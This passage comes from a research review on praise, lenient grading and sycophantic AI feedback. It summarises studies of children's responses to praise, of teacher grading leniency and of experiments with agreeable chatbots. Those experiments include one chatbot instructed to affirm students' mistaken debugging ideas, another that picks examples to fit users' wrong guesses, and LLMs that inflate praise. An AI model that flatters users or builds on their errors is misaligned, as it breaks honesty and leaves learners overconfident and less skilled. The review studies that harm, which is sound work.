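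In experiments by Meyer and colleagues, older students took praise for a success as a sign that the teacher thought they had little ability, and criticism after a failure as a sign that the teacher thought they had a lot. Younger children took both at face value. This is a further reason to doubt that flattery reliably builds confidence. But the effect depends on students having a theory about the teacher's motives, and people may not think a chatbot has any.

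Hattie and Timperley cite research linking undeserved success to self-handicapping, which means creating an excuse for failure in advance, for example by not preparing. Berglas and Jones, who studied self-handicapping, thought it came from plentiful rewards that left people unsure what they had done to earn them. People in that position have a success to protect but don't know how to repeat it. AI feedback that praises good and bad drafts equally could leave learners just as unsure, though this is speculation.

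Students still like praise. In one survey of adolescents that Hattie and Timperley cite, 64% wanted quiet praise for doing well, 26% wanted loud, public praise, and 10% preferred the teacher to say nothing.

### An incredibly beautiful drawing

Most research on praise doesn't vary how extreme the praise is. Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) varied it in *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, using an experiment with 240 children aged 8 to 12 at a Dutch science museum. Each child copied a Van Gogh painting of roses and was told that a professional painter, who didn't actually exist, would look at the drawing. The child then received a randomly assigned note that said "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing!", "You made a beautiful drawing!" or nothing about the drawing.

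The children then chose what to draw next from four pairs of pictures, each with an easy and a difficult version. The researchers told them they might make many mistakes on the difficult pictures but would learn a lot, and would make few mistakes on the easy ones but learn little. On average, the children chose about two difficult pictures out of four, and the type of praise made no overall difference.

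But the effect of praise depended on the children's self-esteem. Each standard deviation of lower self-esteem went with choosing about 0.26 fewer difficult pictures after inflated praise ("incredibly beautiful") and 0.29 more after plain praise ("beautiful"). With no praise, self-esteem made no reliable difference. Brummelman and colleagues think extreme praise sets a standard that insecure children are afraid of missing next time.

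The effect was modest. Compared with plain praise, inflated praise reliably discouraged children only if their self-esteem was more than 1.3 SD below average, which would be about a tenth of them if the scores followed a bell curve. It reliably encouraged those more than 0.5 SD above average, or nearly a third.

The children rated both kinds of praise as equally sincere, and neither kind made them think the painter doubted their ability. Each child saw only one note and couldn't compare it with anyone else's, which may explain the apparent conflict with Meyer's results. When children compared pupils in *You did incredibly well!* (2023), 76% judged a pupil who got inflated praise less smart than one who got none, and 79% judged the same pupil less smart than one who got modest praise. People who use a chatbot alone are more like the children in the museum, since they rarely see what it tells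 others.

Brummelman and colleagues also asked 712 adults, mostly parents, what they would say to imaginary children who had made a drawing, solved a maths problem or played the piano. The adults used inflated praise for 33% of the children described as having low self-esteem and 18% of those with high self-esteem. When 114 parents gave their own children arithmetic problems at home, children with lower self-esteem again got more inflated praise. The number of problems a child got right made no detectable difference, although most children got nearly all of them right. Adults therefore seem to give the most inflated praise to the children it is most likely to discourage. Similarly, the LLMs in Tan and colleagues' study gave students described as unmotivated more praise than others for identical essays.

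"Inflated" has a narrower meaning in these studies than in comparisons of marks. Brummelman and colleagues counted praise as inflated if it included a very positive word, such as "incredibly" or "perfect", whether or not the work deserved it. The museum experiment therefore shows the effect of extreme wording, but not of feedback that hides faults. The children's choice of pictures also doesn't directly measure whether they learned to draw.

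The central result may be fragile too. Verkoeijen, Polak and Bouwmeester (2018), in *A Practical Illustration of Methods to Deal with Potential Outliers*, reanalysed the museum data using several reasonable rules for spotting unusual data points. They reported that the link between self-esteem and type of praise became much weaker and was no longer statistically significant. A few unusual children may therefore have had a large influence on the original finding. This doesn't show that the finding was wrong, since those children are part of the population being studied.

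A later experiment supports part of the finding. In *Parental praise and children's exploration* (2022), a team that included Brummelman used a virtual reality task to measure how much children varied their movements after failing. Compared with no praise, modest praise made children with lower self-esteem explore more, while inflated praise did not. Modest praise made children with higher self-esteem explore less. The team calls the effects small yet robust. The experiment is not a direct replication, because it used a different task and outcome. It is better evidence that modest praise helps children with lower self-esteem than that inflated praise harms them, since inflated praise only failed to help.

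### The case for encouragement

People usually give generous feedback because they expect the truth to put the learner off, and some evidence supports them. In Kluger and DeNisi's data, feedback designed to discourage was the only kind in the table with a negative average effect (−0.14), meaning that people did worse than if they had received no feedback. Hattie and Timperley also cite research in which people with little confidence in their own ability reacted to negative feedback by feeling bad, losing motivation and blaming their ability more than their effort. Positive feedback made people more likely to return to an activity and to say they found it interesting.

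A learner who stops writing gets no more feedback. If a kind comment keeps a beginner writing for another month, the extra practice could help more than an accurate list of faults in the first draft. Meta-analyses can't easily detect this benefit because they pool only the outcomes that studies measured, and learners who quit often don't take the final test.

Hattie and Timperley describe work by Van-Dijk and Kluger, who found that positive feedback motivated people more than negative feedback on tasks they wanted to do, and less on tasks they had to do. A hobby novelist may therefore benefit more from a warm chatbot than a student with a compulsory essay. But Hattie and Timperley also cite research by Podsakoff and Farh, in which people who got negative feedback became dissatisfied with their performance, set higher goals and did better than those who got positive feedback or none. Hattie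 and Timperley take this to apply to students who are committed to the goal, which makes the two findings hard to reconcile.

Success can also make students with low confidence more cautious. According to Hattie and Timperley, some avoid further tasks after an early success because another attempt could only spoil it. The children who chose easy drawings after hearing that their own drawing was incredibly beautiful may have reasoned the same way.

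This evidence supports kindness more strongly than inflation. Feedback meant to discourage is very different from an accurate account of what is wrong, especially one that explains how to fix it. Children with low self-esteem responded well to plain praise in both the museum and the virtual reality experiment, and more extreme praise brought them no further benefit. A teacher can praise what a weak essay does well, say that the rest can be fixed and explain how, without raising its mark. Hattie and Timperley found that telling people they are wrong does little good without information about what to do next, so blunt criticism is no substitute for this kind of feedback.

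The argument for inflated feedback is strongest for beginners who would quit if they learned how far their work falls short, however gently a teacher told them. Such beginners surely exist, but these meta-analyses can't show how common they are.

### Meta-analyses of digital and AI feedback

*A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) pooled 116 interventions in which students got feedback through digital learning environments. The average effect was 0.41 (standard error 0.05), so the true average probably lies between about 0.3 and 0.5. That is close to the figures for feedback in general. Even simple feedback, such as telling students whether an answer was right, worked better than none. The effect also varied with the subject, the type of assessment, what the feedback focused on and how much control the learner had.

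Digital feedback includes much more than chatbots. A quiz program that checks answers against a correct key can't inflate its feedback. An average over such tools shows that feedback can be useful without coming from a human, but it is weak evidence about LLMs that comment on open-ended work. Brummer and colleagues do not report leniency among the main influences.

A meta-analysis by Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, compares AI feedback with human feedback on three outcomes: students' performance, their perception of the feedback, and their learning dispositions, meaning attitudes and habits such as motivation. None of these outcomes measures how lenient the feedback was.

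The pooled difference between AI and teacher feedback can't isolate the effect of leniency, because the two also differ in speed, length and availability. If AI's advantages in those areas helped students as much as inflation harmed them, the pooled difference would be zero. It could also be zero if the teachers were just as lenient, as the Edinburgh supervisors were with their own students' reports.

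Students' perceptions are even less useful for detecting harm. Hattie and Timperley warned in 2007 against treating the feeling that feedback is desirable as evidence that it improves performance. Scores on students' work are a better measure if the students no longer have the AI's suggestions in front of them.

If the original trials recorded leniency, a future meta-analysis could test whether trials with more lenient AI had smaller effects on later unaided tests. Researchers would need independent marks for a sample of the work that received AI feedback to calculate the AI's mean bias and compression and count the serious faults it missed. Lenient tools might still differ from strict ones in other ways, such as the quality of their explanations. Trials that randomly assigned students to strict or lenient versions of the same tool would avoid that problem.

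## What lenient grading does to students in the long run

Students whose teachers grade generously across the board do slightly worse on later tests, go to college slightly less often and earn slightly less as young adults. However, leniency that only turns fails into passes helps some students finish high school. Economists have followed some of these students for eight years after high school, longer than ChatGPT has existed. But human teachers graded these students, and the grades counted towards a diploma, so this is indirect evidence about AI.

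### Why an easier standard can help or harm

In *A Simple Model of Educational Standards*, Costrell (1994) imagines a school that awards a single diploma, and employers who see only whether an applicant has it. Students gain nothing by working harder than the diploma requires, so each one does either just enough to graduate or no work. Students who find the work harder or mind it more give up more readily.

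Suppose the highest standard each student will work to meet ranges evenly from 0 to 100, so that another 1% give up each time the standard rises by a point. Graduates become as productive as the standard requires, and those who give up have a productivity of 0. At a standard of 50, half the students graduate and the average productivity of all students is 25. At a standard of 40, 60% graduate but the average falls to 24, because the extra graduates add less than the others lose by working less. At a standard of 60, the average is also 24, because too many students give up.

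In general, average income is highest where the gain from a slightly higher standard equals the loss:

1 − F(s) = f(s) × (s − y₀)

Here s is the standard, F(s) is the share of students who give up, f(s) is the share who would give up if the standard rose by another point, and y₀ is the productivity of someone who has given up. In the example, both sides equal 0.5 at a standard of 50. Costrell shows that a policymaker who dislikes inequality will choose a lower standard than this, because the students who give up are the ones who end up poorest.

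Betts (1998), in *The Impact of Educational Standards on the Level and Distribution of Earnings*, by contrast, presents a model in which a higher standard can raise the earnings of the least able people as well as the most able. Betts and Costrell (2000), in *Incentives and Equity Under Standards-Based Reform*, explain that employers judge people without a diploma partly by the average ability of everyone without one, and a higher standard puts more capable people in that group.

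Betts and Costrell also consider a school that raises its pass mark from a level that 10% of students fail to one that 20% would fail if nobody changed their behaviour. Leniency reverses this example. When the pass mark drops, students near the 20th percentile, who had been working hard just to pass, can relax, while students near the 10th percentile, who had given up, have a reason to try again. Effort doesn't change among students at the very bottom, who fail either way, or those well above the pass mark, who pass either way.

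Real teachers also decide how hard it is to get an A or a B, so leniency can reduce effort at any level. The theory doesn't predict how many students will work less, and the evidence from changes in graduation requirements is mixed. Gershenson, Holt and Tyner (2022), in *Making the Grade*, cite research in which tougher course requirements brought modest gains in achievement but fewer graduates, and exit exams lowered graduation rates among weaker and low-income students. By contrast, Costrell cites an analysis by Jacobson in which the bottom fifth of students improved and the middle three-fifths got worse in states that introduced minimum tests for graduation.

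### Measuring a teacher's leniency

*Easy A’s, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) uses records from two very different school systems. The Los Angeles records cover 868,217 high school students from 2004 to 2013. About 55% of them graduated within five years, and they failed about a third of their maths courses. In the Maryland records, which cover 2013 to 2023, 92% graduated and students failed about 3% of their maths courses. Los Angeles tested its students more often, which makes effects on learning easier to detect. The Maryland records follow students into college and work.

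To measure leniency, Denning and colleagues predict each student's grade in maths or English from the student's score on that year's state test, the previous year's grades and test scores, and other facts such as absences and suspensions. A teacher's leniency is the average amount by which the students' grades exceed the prediction:

grade = prediction from the student's scores and record + teacher's leniency + chance

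Suppose two teachers have classes with identical scores and records, but one class's grades average 2.7 on the usual 4-point scale and the other's average 2.4. The first teacher is 0.3 points more lenient. FutureEd's *New Evidence Highlights Potential Long-Term Costs of Grade Inflation*, a column by the education reporter Jill Barshay, describes leniency of 0.2 points or more as substantial. A 0.2-point difference is roughly the gap between a B and just under a B-plus.

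Denning and colleagues then repeat the calculation for passing instead of the grade, to measure how readily a teacher turns an F into a D. In this section, "general leniency" refers to the first measure and "pass-mark leniency" to the second. They calculate a teacher's score for each year using only data from that teacher's other years. Otherwise, an unusually cooperative class might both raise the teacher's score and do well later, which would create a false link between leniency and later success.

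The researchers checked the measure of leniency in two ways. First, they tested whether it predicts the grades of students whose own grades weren't used to calculate it. When it predicted an extra 0.1 grade points, students got an extra 0.103 to 0.108. Second, they tested whether lenient teachers get different kinds of students, using facts left out of the prediction, such as grades from two years earlier and, in Maryland, race, sex and family income. They found almost no sign of this. But the second check can cover only what the records contain. If lenient teachers get more students with little ambition, and those students' earlier grades and absences don't reflect it, the check would miss the difference.

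A teacher might also score high by building skills that earn good grades without raising test scores, such as working in groups. Denning and colleagues reply that such skills should help students the following year, but these teachers' students do worse. Such skills are therefore unlikely to explain most of the measure, though individual teachers may well be both lenient and good at teaching group work.

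### Later tests, graduation and college

The table shows the effect of one year with maths and English teachers who are on average 1 SD more lenient than usual. Estimates marked "n.s." are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | General leniency, Los Angeles | General leniency, Maryland | Pass-mark leniency, Los Angeles | Pass-mark leniency, Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next maths test (SD) | −0.024 | +0.002 (n.s.) | −0.001 (n.s.) | −0.003 (n.s.) |
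| Next English test (SD) | −0.021 | −0.008 | +0.003 (n.s.) | +0.001 (n.s.) |
| Repeated the year (percentage points) | +0.2 (n.s.) | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Graduated within five years (percentage points) | −0.8 | −0.1 | +0.5 (n.s.) | +0.2 |

The effect on learning is small, since a fall of 0.024 SD is about a third of a mark on a test with an SD of 15. For comparison, a 1 SD difference in how well teachers raise test scores changed the next maths score by 0.118 SD, about five times as much. In Los Angeles, general leniency lowered scores about equally for students with above-average and below-average grades in eighth grade, so the best students were not the only ones who eased off.

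In Maryland, students who had generally lenient teachers were 0.6 percentage points less likely to be in college a year after they should have finished high school. The drop was 0.7 points among students whose eighth-grade marks were below the median and 0.2 among the rest. Overall, students who had these teachers were slightly less likely to complete a two-year degree, but no less likely to complete a bachelor's degree.

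Pass-mark leniency mostly helped weaker students. In Los Angeles, it raised the graduation rate by 0.8 points among students with below-median marks and by 0.1 among the rest. The later benefits were more limited. More of the Maryland students enrolled in two-year college programmes, but fewer enrolled in bachelor's programmes and slightly fewer completed them. They earned $40 to $74 more a year for the first three years after high school, but the difference then faded. Denning and colleagues suggest that employers first pay for the diploma and later for what the worker can do.

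### What the earnings loss comes to per student

A teacher with one standard deviation more general leniency reduces the combined lifetime earnings of each year's students by $213,872, or about $2,325 for each of the 92 students a typical Maryland teacher has. FutureEd's column uses a total of $160,000, which it originally reported as the loss per student. FutureEd has since corrected this to the total for the whole group, and puts the loss per student at $42 to $133 a year.

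Denning and colleagues start from actual pay. General leniency lowered average earnings by $56 in the first year after students should have finished high school and by $145 in the sixth. Over the six years, the loss averaged about 0.9% of pay. They apply that percentage to $522,000, an estimate of one person's lifetime earnings in present value, and multiply by 92 students. They then halve the result because the measure averages over two teachers:

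0.009 × $522,000 × 92 ÷ 2 ≈ $216,000

The small difference from $213,872 presumably comes from rounding the percentage.

This calculation assumes that people keep losing 0.9% of their pay for the rest of their careers, so the lifetime total is much too high if the loss fades. The estimated losses in the seventh and eighth years, $98 and $23, are only about 0.5% and 0.1% of average pay, and neither is statistically significant. But few of the students had been out of school that long, so these estimates are too imprecise to show that the loss fades.

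The pay records cover only employers that report to Maryland's unemployment insurance system, so people who became self-employed, and presumably those who moved away, count as earning nothing. If students of strict teachers were more likely to leave the state for good jobs, the true loss from lenient grading would be larger than the estimate.

### Lenient teachers or weaker teachers?

Lenient teachers also tend to raise their students' test scores less. The correlation between a teacher's general leniency and their contribution to test scores ("value added") was −0.41 in Los Angeles and −0.31 in Maryland. The students of lenient graders might therefore do worse later because they had weaker teaching.

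Denning and colleagues deal with this problem by including value added in the same analysis, along with pass-mark leniency and a measure of how teachers affect behaviour such as attendance. The resulting change in the Los Angeles results shows how large the problem is.

| Effect of general leniency, Los Angeles | On its own | Allowing for the other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Next maths test (SD) | −0.055 | −0.024 |
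| Next English test (SD) | −0.031 | −0.021 |
| SAT score (points out of 2,400) | −11.9 | −1.6 (n.s.) |

Allowing for teachers' value added removes more than half of the apparent harm in maths and nearly all of the harm to scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, though the two columns don't cover exactly the same students. The 0.02 SD that remains could still be too large, because value added is a noisy estimate of teaching quality, and allowing for it removes only part of the influence of teaching quality. It could also be too small. If leniency makes students learn less during the year, it lowers the teacher's value added, so allowing for value added removes some of the harm that leniency did.

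Weak teaching is a less convincing explanation for the lost earnings. In Maryland, the loss in the sixth year was $180 before controlling for the other measures and $145 after. Teachers with high value added didn't raise their students' later pay there, so low value added is unlikely to have reduced it.

Barshay reports that Denning described a "causal chain" of harm but acknowledged that he couldn't measure how much less the students studied. Maryland, the only place where the study follows both test scores and pay, offers only weak support for the natural reading of that chain, that students study less, learn less and so earn less. General leniency there didn't lower maths scores overall and lowered English scores by only 0.008 SD, though scores fell by about 0.03 SD in both subjects among students taking Algebra I. Leniency may have affected study habits or ambition more than anything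 the tests measured.

The benefits of pass-mark leniency should also be read with caution. In Los Angeles, its correlation with general leniency was 0.86, so most teachers who rarely failed anyone also gave As and Bs generously. Analysed alone, pass-mark leniency had no clear effect on graduation there. The 0.5-point gain appears only after adjusting for general leniency, so it depends on the few teachers who were lenient about passing students but not about high grades. In Maryland, the two measures were much less closely related, and the small gain in graduation appears with or without that adjustment.

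### Other studies of strict and lenient graders

Figlio and Lucas (2000), in *Do High Grading Standards Affect Student Performance?*, followed children in grades 3 to 5 in a Florida school district. The state test had five levels designed to match the letter grades, so they could compare teachers' grades directly with test results. They report in Education Next's *The Gentleman's A* that only 9% of the children who got an A from their teachers reached the top level. On a separate test, children gained about an extra fifth of a year's progress for each standard deviation increase in their teacher's grading strictness. Stricter grading neither helped nor harmed children who were far below average.

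Figlio and Lucas compared the same child's progress under strict and lenient teachers, so lasting differences between children can't explain the result, though differences between teachers still could. They argue that strictness isn't just a sign of good teaching, because parents asked to grade their children's teachers were 50% more likely to give a strict teacher a B or below. But parents may simply have resented their children's low marks.

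Gershenson and colleagues studied 365,004 students who took Algebra I in North Carolina. They counted teachers as strict if their students scored higher on the state algebra test than other students with the same course grade. Students scored 0.09 standard deviations (SD) higher on the test for each SD increase in their teacher's strictness. Students of the strictest quarter of teachers later scored 0.04 SD higher in geometry and 0.07 SD higher in Algebra II than students of the most lenient quarter. Students of every race, sex and ability level benefited, and strict grading slightly reduced unexcused absences.

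Good teaching also raises test scores, so a teacher who explains algebra very well and gives the usual grades will look strict on this measure. When Denning and colleagues applied the same measure to their own data, its correlation with value added was 0.76 in Los Angeles. It also failed their check for differences between teachers' students. The estimate of 0.09 SD is therefore probably too high, although it isn't directly comparable with the 0.02 SD in Los Angeles, which comes from tests a year later.

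*Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021) examines introductory courses at the US Naval Academy, where students are randomly assigned to instructors. In some of these courses a committee grades a common final exam, so Insler and colleagues could separate an instructor's effect on exam scores from the grades the instructor chose to give. Instructors who raised exam scores also improved their students' results in the next course. According to Denning and colleagues, instructors who gave higher grades tended to worsen those results. Because assignment was random, lenient instructors didn't get weaker students, but they may still have differed from strict ones in ways that a final exam doesn't measure.

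A policy change avoids that difficulty because it can make the same teachers grade more generously. Denning and colleagues cite Bowden, Rodriguez and Weingarten, who studied such a change in North Carolina and found that inflated grades reduced attendance and lowered some students' scores on the ACT, another college admissions test. General leniency also slightly increased absences in Los Angeles and Maryland. Students who miss more school are probably making less effort, as the theory predicts.

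The main exception is a 2019 thesis by Mozenter, which used a similar measure of leniency for middle school students and found no effect on longer-term outcomes. Overall, the studies provide good evidence that lenient grading slightly reduces learning in the next year or two. The evidence that it reduces pay comes from a single study in one state.

### From grades to AI feedback

Students study partly because high grades help them get into college and find work. If those grades become easier to get, students can study less. Most AI comments don't affect this incentive, because the teacher's standards stay the same when a chatbot calls a draft excellent.

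But a grade also tells students how they are doing, and so does AI feedback. Gershenson and colleagues suggest that low standards may hide what a student needs to improve and create a false sense of achievement that leads to complacency. Overly generous chatbot feedback could do both. A student who then stops revising too soon won't benefit from the teacher's unchanged standards until the grade arrives.

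None of these studies shows how much of the harm comes from the weaker incentive and how much from the misleading information. In Florida, students of strict graders learned more, even though colleges and employers are unlikely to care about an eight-year-old's report card. This suggests that the value of grades to colleges and employers isn't the whole explanation. It doesn't prove that information was responsible, since young children may still work for good grades because their parents want them to.

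Parents may also help more when teachers grade strictly. Figlio and Lucas surveyed families with children in both fourth and fifth grade and found that parents spent more time on homework with the child who had the stricter teacher. A chatbot's comments are usually private, so they will neither prompt parents to help nor reassure them, as long as the school's own reports are accurate.

The benefits of lenient grades transfer even less well to AI feedback. Denning and colleagues cite research by Landaud and colleagues showing that students who got higher grades by chance benefited in the long term. An inflated grade can therefore lead to opportunities that partly make up for lost learning, but a chatbot's praise can't do this because nobody except its user is impressed by it. Leniency at the pass mark helps students by giving them credit for a course they would otherwise have to repeat. A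 chatbot can encourage a failing student but can't give them credit, so the higher graduation rates are not evidence that kind AI feedback keeps students in school.

AI feedback could be more harmful than a lenient teacher because students may be exposed to it for longer. Having a lenient teacher one year barely predicted having another the next, with a correlation of about 0.14 in Los Angeles and almost zero in Maryland. The estimates therefore describe a single year with lenient teachers in two subjects. A student may use the same chatbot in every subject for years, and Corsi and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to make the same marking errors. But students can ignore a chatbot more easily than a teacher, and most still get grades from someone else.

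If schools let AI award marks that count, narrowing the gap between marks for weak and strong essays could weaken students' incentive to study more than raising the average mark would. A marker who adds the same amount to every essay still rewards better work as much as before, except at the top of the scale or where the extra marks carry a student over a grade boundary. In Corsi and colleagues' study, the AI's marks differed much less between weak and strong essays than the teachers' marks did. Students who noticed this would have less reason to turn a passable essay into a good one. None of the studies of lenient teachers tested this effect, because they measured how high the grades were and how many students passed, not how many extra marks students got for better work.

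## What experiments with agreeable AI show about skill and self-assessment

In experiments, AI that went along with people's mistaken ideas left them more confident and less successful. When people revised emails with AI feedback, however, flattery made no detectable difference to the final drafts. The researchers controlled how agreeable the AI was, so they could directly measure how that affected people. But most sessions lasted minutes, and none of the researchers tested people again weeks later without AI.

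### Examples that fit a wrong guess

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the underlying rule by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "even numbers rising by two" and proposed sets that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12. Wason's rule was only that the numbers increase, so these sets fitted it too and the guess looked right.

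In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 participants to guess a rule about sets of three numbers from examples supplied by a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Each participant saw 2-4-6, wrote down a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. They did the same after each of two further examples.

Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" can learn that the guess is wrong from 2-8-14, which obeys the real rule but breaks the guessed one. The set 8-10-12 obeys both, so it can't show which is right. A chatbot that picks examples to suit the guess will keep producing sets like 8-10-12.

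Such examples can raise confidence even in someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a participant thinks "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and that one in ten sets of even numbers happens to rise by two. If the chatbot were choosing at random among sets that obey the rule, a set that rises by two would be ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one:

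new odds = old odds × (chance of the example under the narrow rule ÷ chance under the broad rule) = 1 × (1 ÷ 0.1) = 10 to 1

One example takes the participant from 50% to 91% sure of the narrow rule, and a second takes them to 99%. The participant's only mistake is to assume that the examples are a fair sample. The chatbot chose them because they fitted the guess, and would have chosen them whichever rule was true, so the participant should have stayed at 50%.

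Batista and Griffiths prove that a whole group of such reasoners gets no closer to the truth on average. If half the group guesses each rule and the chatbot draws every example from the person's own guess, everyone who guessed the narrow rule becomes 91% sure of it. Of those who guessed the broad rule, nine in ten see a set that disproves the narrow rule. The rest see a set that rises by two, and they become 91% sure of the narrow rule. The group's average belief in the narrow rule is 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.91, which is still 0.5, even though everyone has become more certain.

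The participants behaved much as this argument predicts.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the ordinary chatbot. Batista and Griffiths had not registered a prediction about this comparison in advance, but the gap is about 24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 34), so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the random group, 16% dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guess. This dropout could distort the confidence figures a little but can't explain a fivefold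 difference in discovery.

Examples that contradicted people's guesses helped them discover the rule less than random examples did, and the difference in discovery between contradicting and fitting examples could easily be chance. Contradiction may have helped little because a set like 2-8-14 has a pattern of its own, which could lead someone from "rising by two" to "rising by equal steps", still short of the real rule. Contradiction did improve calibration. People who never found the rule were right to lose confidence, and theirs fell by 15.8 points when the examples contradicted their guess but rose by 10.5 when the examples fitted it.

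Praise itself seems to have done little damage. Another group used a chatbot that was told to validate their thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but was told nothing about examples. In that group 11.8% found the rule, more than with the ordinary chatbot, though the difference may well be due to chance. The choice of examples kept people from finding the rule. Although every example was true, together they were misleading, much as accurate comments on an essay are misleading if they leave out its faults.

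The experiment is only partly comparable to essay feedback. The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on a number puzzle with nothing at stake, and the chatbot supplied evidence rather than judging a piece of work. A student who pastes in a whole essay at least gives the chatbot the text that contains the faults.

### Debugging with a chatbot that agrees

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, used a task much closer to coursework. They recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning and gave each two faulty programs to repair. One predicted which people earn high incomes and the other predicted wine quality. Each program contained four planted mistakes, such as failing to adjust for data in which one group outnumbered the other ten to one.

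The students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot for each. Before each reply, another LLM that had the solutions identified what the student had misunderstood and passed this on to the chatbot. One chatbot had instructions to support the student's beliefs anyway. The other did not, and it usually corrected the misunderstanding. On questions that contained no misunderstanding, the two were about equally accurate.

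Bo and colleagues scored the students' programs on a scale where 0% is the original faulty version and 100% is a version with all four mistakes fixed. Students averaged 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, which is statistically no better than leaving the program alone. Scores with the agreeable chatbot varied so widely that some students must have made their programs worse.

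Before and after the session, students rated 12 statements about each program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). After students used the corrective chatbot, their ratings moved towards the right answers, and their wrong beliefs in particular weakened. After they used the agreeable chatbot, their wrong beliefs barely changed. The number of statements students rated on the correct side of zero did not differ reliably between the chatbots, so correction changed their calibration (how sure they were) more than their knowledge.

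The agreeable chatbot did less harm to the beliefs of students who used chatbots often. The estimated harm was 21.6 points on the confidence scale, and about 17 points less for heavy users, who may have learned to discount a chatbot's agreement. But at most nine of the 24 students used chatbots less than daily, so the comparison relies on very few people.

Students put mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to a similar extent, but following unhelpful advice took up 47% of their work with the agreeable chatbot and 3% with the corrective one. One student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot." This student had asked the agreeable chatbot about a problem the program didn't have, received code to fix it, and spent several exchanges trying to get that code to run.

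Correction didn't always work either. Another student was sure that one program could not be overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere). The corrective chatbot said plainly that it was overfitting, which was one of the planted mistakes. The student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable, still doubting that overfitting was the problem.

When the researchers asked the 24 students to compare the two chatbots, 7 mentioned something related to agreeableness, 5 noticed a difference but attributed it to things like formatting or depth of explanation, and 12 noticed no difference. The experiment's best-known figure, that 71% of the students did not notice the difference between the chatbots, is slightly inaccurate because it includes the 5 who noticed a difference but missed the agreeableness.

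The students noticed some of the consequences. They rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but they thought the corrective one had improved their program more and offered them more alternative ideas. Some blamed themselves for the difference, which would give them no reason to distrust the agreeable chatbot next time. One student, for example, thought the session with it had gone badly because of their own uninformed questions.

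Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between 49% and 5% is probably larger than agreeableness would cause in ordinary use. The corrective chatbot had a hidden list of the user's misunderstandings, which an ordinary chatbot lacks, so it was unusually good at correcting them. The researchers also encouraged students to begin with their own theories, which gave the agreeable chatbot something to agree with. In pilot sessions, when people asked open questions such as what was wrong with the code, the two chatbots behaved much alike.

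The agreeable chatbot also gave worse advice by design. The experiment shows that a chatbot harms students when it builds on their mistakes, but it does not show whether too much praise harms them when the advice is sound.

### When praise replaces correction

A classroom experiment comes closer to testing praise. In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) gave 321 students at academically selective high schools in Japan seven multiple-choice biology questions as holiday homework. Students who chose a wrong answer read a comment GPT-5 had written in advance, then tried again. The researchers randomly assigned one of six comment styles for each question. In the plain style, GPT-5 wrote whether the answer was right and explained the relevant biology without giving away the solution. In the positive style, it also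 praised whatever was right in the student's reasoning and added encouragement.

After plain comments, 64% of students got the question right on their next attempt, the best result of any style. Positive comments did significantly worse, probably because more than half of them gave no concrete guidance about what to correct. GPT-5 had instructions to add praise to the feedback, but it often gave praise instead of a correction.

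Praise may not be the only cause, because comments that included a checklist of steps or more advanced material also did worse than plain ones. Almost anything that drew attention away from the question seems to have hurt, which fits Kluger and DeNisi's theory that feedback works best when it keeps attention on the task. The comments also weren't strictly inflated, since they still told students that the answer was wrong. A second attempt at the same question a moment later shows whether a comment was useful, but it doesn't test whether the student would remember the biology in an exam.

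Teachers who ask an AI tool to be encouraging could check for this fairly easily by crossing out the praise in a sample of its comments and seeing whether any correction is left.

### Revising an email

People usually bring AI a draft of their own, and Naveed and Fain tested this situation in one of their two experiments with people. They randomly assigned each of 198 US adults to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They had also tested three of these versions for sycophancy (one told to be objective, one with no special instructions and one told to flatter). The fourth was mildly flattering, affirming the user first and raising concerns gently.

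Everyone wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a first draft alone, got feedback at least twice and submitted a revised draft. The AI could point out problems and suggest a word or short phrase, but it had instructions not to rewrite the email. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then marked every draft from 0 to 5 using the scoring guide for the email task in TOEFL, a widely used test of English. Its input did not include which version had given the feedback or whether a draft was the first or the last.

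| Version of the AI | Average words added | Average gain in mark (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 14.65 | +0.34 |
| No special instructions | 8.88 | +0.29 |
| Mildly flattering | 6.69 | +0.32 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.78 | +0.24 |

People who got objective feedback added about eight more words than people who got mildly flattering feedback, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They may have worked harder, but added words are a crude measure of effort, and a broader measure of how much the text changed did not differ reliably between the versions. People who got strong flattery also added slightly more words than those who got mild flattery, which would be unexpected if flattery steadily reduced effort.

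The final emails were about equally good in all four groups. After adjusting for first-draft quality, users of the strongly flattering version scored 0.04 points higher than users of the ordinary version (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.19). A large harm is therefore unlikely. But the average gain from feedback was only about 0.3 points, so a loss of 0.11 points would still have cancelled more than a third of it.

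There are several reasons why this experiment might miss a real effect:

- The task was easy. Nearly two-thirds of the participants called their written English advanced, and the instructions listed what each email had to include, so people could check their drafts without any help.
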